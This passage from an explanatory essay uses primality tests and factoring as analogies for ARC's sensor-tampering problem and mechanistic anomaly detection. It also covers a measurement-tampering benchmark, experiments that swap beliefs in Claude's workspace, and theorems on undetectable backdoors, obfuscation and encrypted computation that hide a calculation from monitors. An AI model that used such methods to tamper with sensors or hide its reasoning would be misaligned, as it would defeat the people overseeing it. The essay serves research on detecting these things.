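Some composite numbers, known as Carmichael numbers, also pass the test. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If p is prime and a isn't a multiple of p, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Subtracting 1 from each prime factor of 561 gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore by 561, for every base a that shares no factor with 561. In the form of the test given above, 561 passes for the other bases too, so repeating the test with more bases cannot expose it.

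A prime passes the test because it has only one prime factor, itself, whereas 561 passes because of a coincidence among its three prime factors. In ARC's analogy, a powerful AI predicts what security cameras will show, and people choose plans for which it predicts reassuring pictures. The pictures might be reassuring because everyone is safe or because someone has tampered with the cameras. Similarly, the signal for "checked" could come from a real multiplication or from an edit that switches it on, like the Surgeon's edits in latent adversarial training.

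A better test, Rabin–Miller, can distinguish 561 from a prime because it also checks smaller powers. For base 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. Modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1, so 561 must be composite.

ARC hopes that there is always a better test for telling sufficiently different mechanisms apart, and it knows of no clear counterexample. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found stronger ones, and ARC sees no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to those. Training might likewise produce a network that responds to tampering without producing a way to detect it. The post gives a rough guess of 20 percent for the chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors.

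If the claim is false, better interpretability tools might not help. An observer might understand every step of the network's calculation and still have no efficient way to tell which mechanism was operating on a given input. Similarly, someone can understand every step of the Fermat test and still not know whether a number that passed it is prime.

Factoring 8633 is easier in one respect, because the observer can detect false factors by multiplying them, without examining the mechanism that produced them. ARC's problem returns when someone plants the true factors as the result of a calculation that never happened, since only the mechanism is then wrong.

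### Looking for an unusual mechanism

ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection as a solution. The observer collects cases in which the result is trustworthy and studies how the model's internals produce it. When the same result appears in a new case, the observer checks whether it arose in the same way, and treats it as suspect if it didn't. The observer doesn't need examples of tampering or knowledge of the editor's method, which would be an advantage over classifiers that need training for each kind of edit.

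For factoring, the trusted cases could be thousands of runs on a secure machine in which the model finds the factors of a number and multiplies them to check. The weakness is that an unusual mechanism may be valid. If the model used trial division in all the trusted runs and then factored 8633 by writing it as 93² − 4², it would reach 89 × 97 by a valid method that was absent from the detector's trusted cases.

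*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned a version of ARC's problem into a practical test with four datasets. In one, a short program begins with a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" then run code that may remove the diamond, replace it or interfere with the sensors. Three measurements check the vault: how shiny its contents are, how hard they are, and whether printing them produces the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and print "Diamond".

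The detector learns from two groups of examples. In the trusted group, the programs are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted group, all three measurements are positive for half of the programs, and one in five of those successes is fake, but the fakes aren't labeled. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

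Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. Yet a model trained on the true answers could easily detect whether the diamond was still in the vault. The difficulty was getting a model to report the truth when nobody could supply correct answers for the suspicious cases. An observer who suspects a planted calculation has the same difficulty, although one with a clean copy could at least create practice cases by planting calculations.

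The benchmark does not test an AI editing its own memory. Roger and colleagues created the mismatches themselves instead of training an AI to tamper, and the tampering was in the programs and stories that the models read.

### Could another part of the model disagree?

The workspace experiments show that a model can act on two conflicting values at once. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the workspace directions for "Spanish" and "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also detected the change of language when the researchers inserted a French sentence, even though its workspace represented the whole passage as French.

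They found the same split with a number. Claude normally gave the length of a line of text as 46 characters. After a swap in the workspace, it said 65 but kept breaking lines at about the original length. So an editor might change the information that a model reports and reasons with while a more automatic process keeps using the old information. Edits to weights may also leave old information in place, since Holmov and colleagues' mask recovered many facts that the edits had only suppressed.

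Showing that no conflict exists is much harder than finding one. A probe can rule out only the representations it was built to detect, and an attribution graph can rule out influences only for the input it covers. The workspace accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations. A decoder that explains 60 to 80 percent leaves the rest undescribed, and longer training doesn't reliably fix this. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method when Qwen answered maths problems without writing out its working. The descriptions' scores rose early in training and then fell, even as the reconstructions continued to improve.

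A model that believes 8633 = 79 × 107 can still multiply 79 by 107 and find the error, but it doesn't hold the true belief until it does so. To show that the model has no conflicting belief, an observer therefore needs to rule out only states that would make it act on different factors in some situation. The observer could test the obvious situations, such as questions about remainders and programs that use the factors. These tests would miss what is essentially a backdoor, a conflict that affects the model's behaviour only on an input nobody has thought of.

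### Backdoors that no one can find

A backdoor makes a program behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect. Their main results use digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The key holder can slightly alter any input to trigger the backdoor.

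An observer who can only run the backdoored model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. In a stronger version, even an observer who can read all the weights cannot distinguish the two models. These proofs assume that standard cryptography is secure and that the observer doesn't see a triggered input. They also apply only to specially constructed models, so they don't show that every backdoor can be hidden.

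The same researchers showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, provided the model gives similar answers to similar inputs. That condition suits photographs much better than factoring, because adjacent numbers can have very different factors. For example, the prime factors of 8633 are 89 and 97, while those of 8634 are 2, 3 and 1439.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task, which is to judge one suspicious input at a time. They describe it as a game:

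1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f, whose output is 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that gives a different output from f on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, along with the function's full description, and has to say which.

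The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small enough. The defender ignores the function's output on the suspicious input and tries to predict it from the outputs on random inputs. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function. The best possible chance of winning is roughly

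1 − c · d · ε,

where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the allowed kind can assign every possible combination of outputs. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender fails about 0.1 percent of the time, leaving out the constant. Large neural networks can fit vastly more combinations, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

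This defence can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues also prove that a fast one exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the functions from examples. Some classes of functions have a fast defence but no fast learning algorithm, at least when programs have access to a shared source of random answers.

The most relevant example for interpretability is the decision tree, which reaches an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Reaching a particular endpoint after 30 questions requires 30 particular answers, which a random input gives with probability 1/2³⁰. Even if a tree has 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million takes 30 questions or more. A very rare trigger has to lead to a deep endpoint, one that takes many questions to reach, in either the original tree or the altered one. Random inputs seldom reach such endpoints, so the defender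 can detect the trigger by counting questions. This defence is mechanistic because it examines how the tree reached its output and ignores the output itself.

Such defences can also fail in simple ways. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula with a backdoor that fires on a single input. Checking each part of the formula for unusual combinations of values would not catch it, because on random inputs every part receives each possible combination at least one time in eight. The backdoor becomes obvious only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form. A detector that checks each neuron separately could likewise miss a planted belief if each neuron's activity looked normal on its own.

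### Scrambled programs and encrypted numbers

By contrast, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Their proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse (multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate). It also assumes that there is an efficient way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with identical behaviour. Cryptographers call this indistinguishability obfuscation and have constructed it from well-studied assumptions.

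The attacker starts with a function that uses a secret key to give each input a random-looking output. After learning the trigger input, the attacker alters the key so that it still works for every other input but reveals nothing about the correct output for the trigger. The attacker then writes the wrong output for the trigger into the program and scrambles the program's code. The defender can see the program's output but cannot compute the correct one, so they can do hardly better than guess whether the output is wrong. With the original key, the defender would find the backdoor at once, much as a clean copy exposes an edited fact.

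Encryption could hide a calculation in another way. The RSA key described earlier, which raises a number to the fifth power, turns 2 into 32 and 3 into 243. Multiplying 32 by 243 gives 7776, which is 6⁵, the encrypted form of 6. The computer has multiplied 2 by 3 without storing either number or their product in readable form. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows addition, which makes it possible to do calculations in general on encrypted numbers.

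If a network did its factoring this way, a probe or decoder would recover only encrypted values, provided the encryption is secure and the key is somewhere the observer can't look. The computation would also be extremely slow. If the model has to use the factors in its own answers and reasoning, it must decrypt them somewhere, which puts the key or the unencrypted factors in its runtime memory. This makes a belief harder to hide than a calculation, since a belief by definition has to be available in many situations.

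### Do trained networks behave like worst cases?

These proofs show that no efficient method can catch every possible backdoor, but not that ordinary networks are unreadable. Christiano and colleagues think normal training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuit. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in the looser sense that its workings are tangled. Developers also have the training data and a record of the training process, which may help in the same way as the original key.

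The reply is more convincing for beliefs that a network learns in training than for deliberate edits, because an editor who wants to avoid detection can choose a worst case. But the editor would still have to build the cryptography into an existing transformer without disturbing its other abilities, and general-purpose obfuscation is far too slow for programs of that size. The weight edits in the experiments above used no cryptography.

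ARC takes a similar view of its own problem. Even if some mechanisms are impossible to tell apart, it expects that the difficulty may be manageable for a long time, possibly even when AI systems are well beyond human abilities. One of its fallback plans is to make faking a result harder than achieving it. Faking is probably already harder for 8633, since dividing by twenty-four primes takes less effort than forging every trace of the division. But for a number as large as RSA-896, inserting known factors and a false record of the calculation could take far less effort than factoring the number.
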